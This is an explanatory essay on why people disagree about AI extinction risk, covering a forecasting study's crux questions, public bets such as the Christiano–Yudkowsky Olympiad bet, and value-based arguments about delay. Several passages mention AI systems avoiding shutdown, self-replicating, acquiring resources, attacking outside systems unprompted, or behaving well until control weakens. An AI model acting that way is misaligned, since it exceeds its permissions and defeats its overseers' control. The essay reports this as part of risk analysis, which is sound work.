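Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't understood each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in two months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints.

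### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" camp, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search.

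The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

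| Camp | Median risk before | Median risk after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but the discussions probably caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

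The camps still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the camps' median answers were 32% and 1%.

### How to score a crux

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all were about events that could happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened, and the institute calculated the risk if it didn't.

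A good crux in this study had to be both important and reasonably likely. For example, two AI disasters in a row with rising death tolls would have alarmed the sceptics, but they thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn little from asking about it.

The institute's first measure, value of information, is how far an answer would move one person's forecast on average. It needs a way to measure the distance between two forecasts, *a* and *b*:

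*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

This is how much better a forecaster would expect to score by saying *a* instead of *b* if *a* were correct, under a rule that scores forecasts by their logarithms. It gives changes in very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. If *U* is an existential catastrophe and *C* is a yes to the crux question, then

value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

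In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of a catastrophe at 20% and the chance that a question resolves "yes" at 35%. A yes would raise her risk estimate to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the distances from her original estimate are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the question's value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217. The question therefore has about 2% of the maximum value, which would have made it one of the concerned camp's better cruxes.

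The second measure, value of discrimination, is how far an answer would narrow the gap between two people. If their forecasts are *p* and *q*, the gap is *D*(*p*, *q*) + *D*(*q*, *p*), and

value of discrimination = gap now − [*w* × gap after a yes + (1 − *w*) × gap after a no]

Here *w* combines their two estimates of the probability of a yes, using the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means that the answer would probably widen their disagreement. These formulas reproduce the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published.

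### The best question for narrowing the gap

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy treated early signs of such abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards.

The table gives the forecasts of one pair of participants, identified by the aliases Blake and Yael. Their result on this question was the median of all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

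| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

Blake's odds of a yes are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. Their geometric mean is 0.285, a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, roughly 5% smaller than the present gap of 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%. They convert this to 1.2 percentage points, though averaging the differences in the table directly gives about 1 point.

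If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. A no would bring them closer by reassuring Yael. The gap is expected to narrow only if Blake's view that a yes is unlikely gets some weight. Using Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because people with consistent forecasts can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction.

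This question was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs. For the median pair, the next-best question about 2030 was much weaker. It was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that no single question about the years to 2030 would explain more than about 5–10% of the disagreement.

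### What each camp wanted to know

The next table shows how informative five questions were to each camp's median member, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
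| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become confident that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each camp would have learned most from its own side changing its mind. This was probably because participants trusted their own side to change its mind only for good reasons, and didn't extend that trust to the other camp. The question about alignment researchers would therefore be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. One sceptic, Gus, wrote of these researchers that "if they don't convince me now", a later change of mind shouldn't necessarily count for much either.

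Several popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median participant in both camps would not have changed their estimate of AI risk if American economic growth had risen to an average of 4% a year, or if a law had required companies to test AI before deployment.

Explosive growth mattered more, but the participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned camp gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. So even if Paul Christiano's doubling test settled how fast takeoff was, people could still disagree about how dangerous it was.

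### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Both camps expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

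The sceptics expected such a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned camp. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly starts from a similar view of how technology changes society.

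The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each camp's median probability that at least one would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

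(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.) The camps look much closer here, partly because the period is longer and the list includes outcomes far milder than extinction. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the agreement is better evidence of the participants' general outlook than of the future.

Timing still matters for strategy, because someone who expects the danger after 2100 has a much better reason to wait for more evidence, as Robin Hanson advised. But several sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One considered both a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity "too damn high", and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

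### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the camps had failed to engage with or understand each other. They largely rejected this, because the participants had spent weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well. They call the evidence "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned camp's first listed argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

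Their second explanation, that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030, also left most of the gap unexplained. They found more support for the third, different expectations about the long term. The camps disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every important field, how often it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

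The fourth explanation was that the camps differed in how they reasoned in general, not only about AI. Both believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp thought it was that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent.

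Estimates of extinction risk depend on whether forecasters assume that extinction or survival requires several things to happen. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, again each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%. Many sceptics reasoned in the first way and many concerned participants in the second.

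The concerned camp also relied more on long theoretical arguments. Another commenter suggested that this came from the position they were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The institute has proposed checking whether the same people reason the same way about other subjects, which could test this explanation.

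### How much the study can show

The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so their medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, while everyone in the concerned camp worked on AI or related research, so it's hard to separate the effect of their beliefs from the effect of their training.

The forecasts were unstable. After ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters in a row would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour, the figure was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen. The concerned camp also expected to learn little from most policy changes, yet three of its members lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

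Unclear wording added to the problem. One participant called a ten-minute forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who would judge the result. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found several definitions confusing and thought one condition was much harder to meet than the others for a model that runs only on specialised servers.

The study is also a poor guide to which policies would help. The concerned camp's median risk estimate was 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they didn't. But a world that could agree on a pause would probably be safer in other ways too, so the participants were mostly estimating how dangerous such a world would be rather than what the pause itself would achieve.

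Participants may have missed better cruxes. Several weaker cruxes might also explain much more of the disagreement together than any one does alone, but the institute didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of events.

Such limited changes in belief aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI participants had less reason to change their minds than scholars who run a joint experiment, because the outcomes of most events they chose to watch would not be known until 2030. The AI study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

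### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. This table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
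|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, for example. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with a person's estimates of existential risk. The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but they don't show that the concerned camp was right about extinction, because someone can underestimate AI systems' test scores and still be right that people will control those systems.

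Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, and its latest results on timelines are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If so, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

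The superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on this question. The panel's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they aren't equivalent to the concerned camp of 2023. The forecasts also cover what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill people. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates of extinction risk to 5%, and answering it requires a survey in 2030.

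Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, though a yes can come sooner. Among these, AI's recent progress in mathematics bears most directly on whether AI will supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Under the study's rules, researchers at Open Philanthropy judge the answer. The median sceptic gave a yes a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a later survey with a looser condition and a longer period, in which experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

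Neither camp expected a yes answer to change its view of the risk much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no, while the concerned camp's was 20% if yes and about 24% if no. The METR question matters more and runs until the end of 2030. OpenAI's agents have already attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, but the answer will be yes only if an evaluator concludes that models can also plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild.

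## Public dialogues and bets as ways to settle a dispute

In the 2023 study, an institute chose the participants' questions and scored their answers. Most people who disagree about AI don't have that help. Some have tried long public conversations or bets instead.

### Looking for a double crux

CFAR explains double crux with an argument about school uniforms. One person supports uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes, and would drop the policy if that were false. The other thinks this is wishful thinking, but would accept uniforms if it were true. They therefore agree that evidence about whether uniforms have this effect would settle their dispute.

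The two sides first define their terms and pick a specific case to argue about. Each then lists the beliefs that would change their own mind, before seeing the other's list. When they find a belief that appears on both lists, they imagine it turning out true and then false, to check that they really would change sides. If the belief is still too vague to test, they look for another crux that it depends on. CFAR admitted that it had not found a reliable way to search for shared cruxes.

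The method works badly when someone has many reasons for a belief. CFAR mentions people who have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. They could lose three without changing their minds, so none of the eight is a crux. An opponent who wins three arguments in a row will see no effect, and may decide the other person is being stubborn.

Disagreements about takeoff often rest on many connected beliefs. Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt takeoff drew on human evolution, the history of invention, nuclear physics and a low opinion of investors and governments. Some of these beliefs support each other. Someone who already thinks investors miss enormous opportunities will probably see AlphaGo as one they missed, and then treat it as further evidence that investors miss such opportunities. This makes it hard to change one belief while the others stay the same.

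### The 2021 conversations as a method

MIRI hosted conversations in late 2021 in a serious attempt to find the source of such a disagreement. The participants typed in a chatroom, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Yudkowsky talked first with Richard Ngo and then with Christiano. His exchanges with Christiano ran from 14 September to 27 November, with long gaps. Typing let people check facts and answer each other's exact words, but the transcripts are very long and wander between topics.

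The series had no neutral moderator. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the opening exchanges with Ngo while also arguing for Yudkowsky's side. In the later ones, Ajeya Cotra often worked out what each person meant and translated, as CFAR recommends for a third participant. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, she noticed that the two men were using the Wright brothers' first flight as an analogy for different events. Yudkowsky compared it to the arrival of general AI, which was still to come. On Christiano's view, it was more like AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, so AI's first flight had already happened.

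Finding something to bet on was harder. Yudkowsky said that whenever he proposed an event, he was told that today's world was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on what counted as breaking a trend. He imagined that Christiano would claim a trend as his own prediction, that he would reply, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", and that they would fail to bet.

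Cotra also proposed betting on whether people would find larger language models more coherent. GPT-4 came out 18 months later and would have given them an answer, but they never agreed on terms.

Part of the trouble was that each man still misjudged what the other expected. Yudkowsky had named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including good programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers, and that he didn't expect a training run that expensive until after people had faced the main danger from AI. He would have bet on training runs costing $1 billion.

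The conversations clarified why the two disagreed and led Christiano to say what kind of event would seriously challenge his view. But more than two months of discussion by well-informed people produced only one bet.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school pupils, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away, but within the week he looked at past problems and medal thresholds and judged an earlier win more likely.

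*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would reach gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% when Yudkowsky did not name a higher figure. They bet their credibility as forecasters rather than money. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked problem 6.

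They had borrowed their conditions from a public challenge, except that Yudkowsky ignored its demand for open-source software. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out his terms on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

- The developer had to finish the system before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
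- It had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit. Proofs could be in ordinary or formal language.
- It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- A company could mark its own answers if its conclusion was defensible.

These terms still left one difference unresolved. Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, wording that might allow a company to attempt the July problems in December. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

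The late attempt turned out not to matter. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit. IMO coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold that year. OpenAI reached the same score without officially entering, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes, and had three former medallists mark its proofs. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

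Yudkowsky therefore won the bet. Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem also held up, but Yudkowsky had given no figure for comparison.

### How far the result should move anyone

Someone who began by trusting the two forecasters equally can update by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Even odds become |
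|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 67% for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 52% for Christiano |

Christiano called the 2-to-1 shift one bit of credit, because each bit doubles the odds. The table also shows a weakness of the bet. Both men thought the most likely result was no gold, and an observer would have learned almost nothing from that.

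Even the shift to 67% is too large if the question is about takeoff. That update should depend on how likely gold was under each takeoff scenario, but the 8% and 16% were two people's guesses about mathematics. Christiano warned in 2022 that he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a sudden advance there was compatible with his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Someone who gave an AI a 12% chance of gold if takeoff was going to be gradual, and a 14% chance if it was going to be abrupt, should move from 50% to only about 54% in favour of an abrupt takeoff after seeing the result.

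Christiano had planned a larger update. He wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, because it would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradually larger models. But the way AI won gold weakens that reason. He had thought a traditional theorem prover might succeed in a year when the gold threshold was low, whereas both winning systems were language models writing ordinary prose. OpenAI said its model was a general one with very little Olympiad-specific training. Google had given its model extra training on proofs and some hints about Olympiad problems.

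The medal was also a crude measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. A more typical set of problems would have been more informative. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability, since they had one submission per problem and their proofs had no logical gaps.

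Many people had also changed their minds before the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces public forecasts in which the median date for an AI gold medal fell from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 by July 2024. By the time the bet was over, one commenter on Christiano's post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

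### Betting on the end of the world

A straightforward bet on extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because nobody will be alive to pay. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky, the pessimist, $100 up front. If misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

For Yudkowsky, the bet is like a loan that he repays only if the world survives. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he values money in 2030 the same as money in 2017, he expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe by then is above 50%. If he discounts future money at 3% a year, that threshold falls to about 27%. If he would happily borrow at 5.5% anyway, he could take the bet without expecting a catastrophe. So you can't infer much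 about either man's beliefs from the terms unless you know how he values future money.

Caplan also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay him. If he collects in 2030, that will be weak evidence against the view that the catastrophe will come later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute was also hard to settle with a bet, because both thought AI might cause a catastrophe and they disagreed mainly about the years before it. Christiano offered to bet on whether fast economic growth would come first. Yudkowsky could win if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that there was no time left for several years of rapid growth. Christiano found it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out only just before the end. Yudkowsky didn't expect a year of 50% growth, so he might win only on the second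 condition, and there might be no time to agree that it had been met.

### Bets on what AI can do

Bets on capabilities avoid the problem of collecting. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made one with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The bet has a little over a year to run.

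At those stakes, Brundage profits on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. Marcus could think Brundage will probably win and still find the bet attractive, so a win for Brundage would not necessarily show that Marcus was wrong.

The result may also depend heavily on the judges. Three of the tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of these three, and experts could argue for years about whether an AI's novel or discovery was good enough.

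*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet with Michael Vassar that had simpler terms. The two sides mostly borrowed the conditions of an existing forecasting question and named Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement about the result. The post also raises the question of how to turn winning such a bet into "people actually updating".

### Choosing a better question

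Christiano's 2022 post partly answers this, because he wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. The Olympiad also met two other requirements for a good test question, since it had a date and outsiders could agree on who had won. But neither account of takeoff made a strong prediction about it, which weakened it as a test.

The two sides therefore need to say how likely an event would be under each scenario. Suppose an event has an 80% chance in one scenario and a 20% chance in the other. Someone who began by thinking the two scenarios equally likely would give the first an 80% chance if the event happened, and the second an 80% chance if it didn't. With the Olympiad figures, only the less likely result could have changed anyone's mind much.

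Several weaker questions can shift someone's view as much as one strong question if they are reasonably independent. Four results that each favoured the same side by 2 to 1 would raise someone's confidence in that side from 50% to 94%. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred "a bigger portfolio of bets".

The two sides debating *AI 2027* disagree about whether AI agents will be able to carry out open-ended research by the end of 2027. That question would suit such a portfolio if both sides agreed on a passing score and published their probabilities before the agents began the test.

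## Telling disagreements about scenarios from disagreements about values, temperament and interests

A bet can help settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things to happen. If they agree about the risks but not about whether those risks are worth taking, no Olympiad result will help. Many disputes about AI strategy involve both kinds of disagreement, and people may not know which kind drives their own view. Four questions help to separate them:

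1. If both sides accepted the same scenario, would they recommend the same policy?
2. Do they predict different observations?
3. Does evidence change their minds?
4. Can each side state the other's view in terms the other accepts?

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky illustrates the first question. Hanson said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if Yudkowsky's scenario were correct, and Yudkowsky said he would pursue other plans if there were no fast takeoff, so they disagreed mainly about the scenario.

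### How each test can mislead

People give up nothing by answering the first question. Someone who wants to keep building AI may come to believe that careless rivals are a month behind because that belief suits the policy, and then say sincerely that they would stop if those rivals didn't exist. One check is whether they still hold the belief when it is inconvenient. For example, a company that calls its lead tiny when it argues against a pause should tell its investors the same thing.

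The second question can make a real disagreement about scenarios look like something else, because very different scenarios can predict the same observations for years. In Ajeya Cotra's scenario, a dangerous model behaves as well as a safe one until human control weakens. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and expects the answers to come too late. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. He thinks that if progress is gradual, people will eventually see the danger from what existing systems can do (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). How useful the question is therefore depends partly on takeoff speed, which is also in dispute.

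Amodei does fairly well on the third question. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 but called for slowing down in September 2026, citing faster progress and an attack by OpenAI's agents. But people who didn't change their minds aren't necessarily stubborn, since they may have already expected both developments. People can also change their minds because their interests have changed, and then cite evidence as the reason.

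The fourth question resembles what the economist Bryan Caplan calls an ideological Turing test, in which you try to pass for one of your opponents. Mowshowitz tried something similar before criticising Scott Alexander's case against companies stopping alone. He listed the claims he took Alexander to be making, including four assumptions that could justify stopping alone: that alignment will probably fail if the race continues, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help raise awareness. Irving accused Alexander of attacking a strawman, but supporters of stopping alone want different things, so no single summary would satisfy them all. Passing the test doesn't show much either, since participants in the 2023 forecasting study could summarise each other's arguments well and still barely changed their views.

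### A disagreement about values alone

Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to delay AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths from illness and ageing, a year's delay would deprive about 0.8% of the people now alive of their chance of a much longer life.

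Let *p* be the risk of extinction without a delay, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would reduce it. The expected share of people now alive who benefit is 1 − *p* without the delay and 0.992 × (1 − *p* + *d*) with it. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept the delay if *d* is greater than about 0.008 × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 20%, the delay has to reduce the risk by about 0.65 percentage points.

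Someone who also cares about future generations thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, so they accept the delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The table uses the same 20% risk.

| How bad extinction is, compared with the deaths of everyone now alive | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.65 points |
| 10 times as bad | 0.064 points |
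| 1,000 times as bad | 0.00064 points |

If all three people agree that a year's delay would cut the risk from 20% to 19.9%, the person in the first row should oppose the delay and the other two should support it, and no experiment on AI would resolve their disagreement.

You can't work out people's values from the policy they support. A selfish person with a 5% chance of dying within the year would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 4 percentage points or more. A selfish, healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, would accept the delay for a cut of about 0.06 points. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive would accept it for almost the same cut. Bostrom likewise concludes that old and sick people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, although they may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's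 sake.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's calculations count only people who already exist. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true if *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below 33%, so even this calculation depends heavily on a forecast about medicine.

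He then asks how long to wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. This rate is higher than 0.8% because the world's population is young and will age, and it makes his model count more deaths for each year of delay.

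Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. By the formula, the best time to launch is immediately if the initial risk is 10%, after about eight months if it is 20%, after nine years if it is 50% and after 14 years if it is 80%. Whenever the formula gives a delay, the risk at launch is about 19%, which anyone who cares much about future generations would find alarmingly high.

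Counting only people alive today doesn't always favour building superintelligence sooner, though. The pseudonymous commenter random developer thinks we will probably lose control of any superintelligence we build. If it will kill everyone whenever it is built, delaying it by ten years gives eight billion people another 80 billion years of life in total.

Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work and says his results don't imply any particular policy. His more detailed models often favour reaching the capability for superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and, because of AI, doubts he will live to 65, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection seems moral, but it also depends on a forecast, since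 he might judge acceleration differently if he thought the danger were tiny.

### The cost of never building it

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay published on 30 November, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The essay combines this value judgement with a forecast. AI progress depends on investment in the short run and on Moore's law, the long-term improvement in computing hardware, in the long run. If a pause broke the investors' momentum, it would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably mean an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress.

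This forecast supports a long delay better than it supports "never", since hardware would keep improving during the winter. But for someone who counts only people now alive, an 80-year delay is almost as bad as never.

The leading advocates of a halt share much of the value judgement. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They deny that the choice is between now and never, because they expect that rushing would kill everyone and that humanity could build superintelligence safely later. By the first test, their dispute with wolajacy is mainly about what a pause would lead to and how likely a rushed attempt is to succeed.

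A deeper disagreement is about who counts morally. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Caring about the far future normally makes people more cautious about extinction, but it may not if they think happy AIs could replace humans without much loss. Hendrycks would disagree with such people even if they shared his estimate of the risk.

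Values can also affect whether safety research helps. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 analysis by Binder, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers may use them to launch sooner.

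### Moral rules

Some people think building dangerous AI can be wrong even if it lowers the total risk. Mowshowitz argues that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, you should stop unless you have "a damn good reason" to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules as well as by their consequences), but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong by a deontologist's standards.

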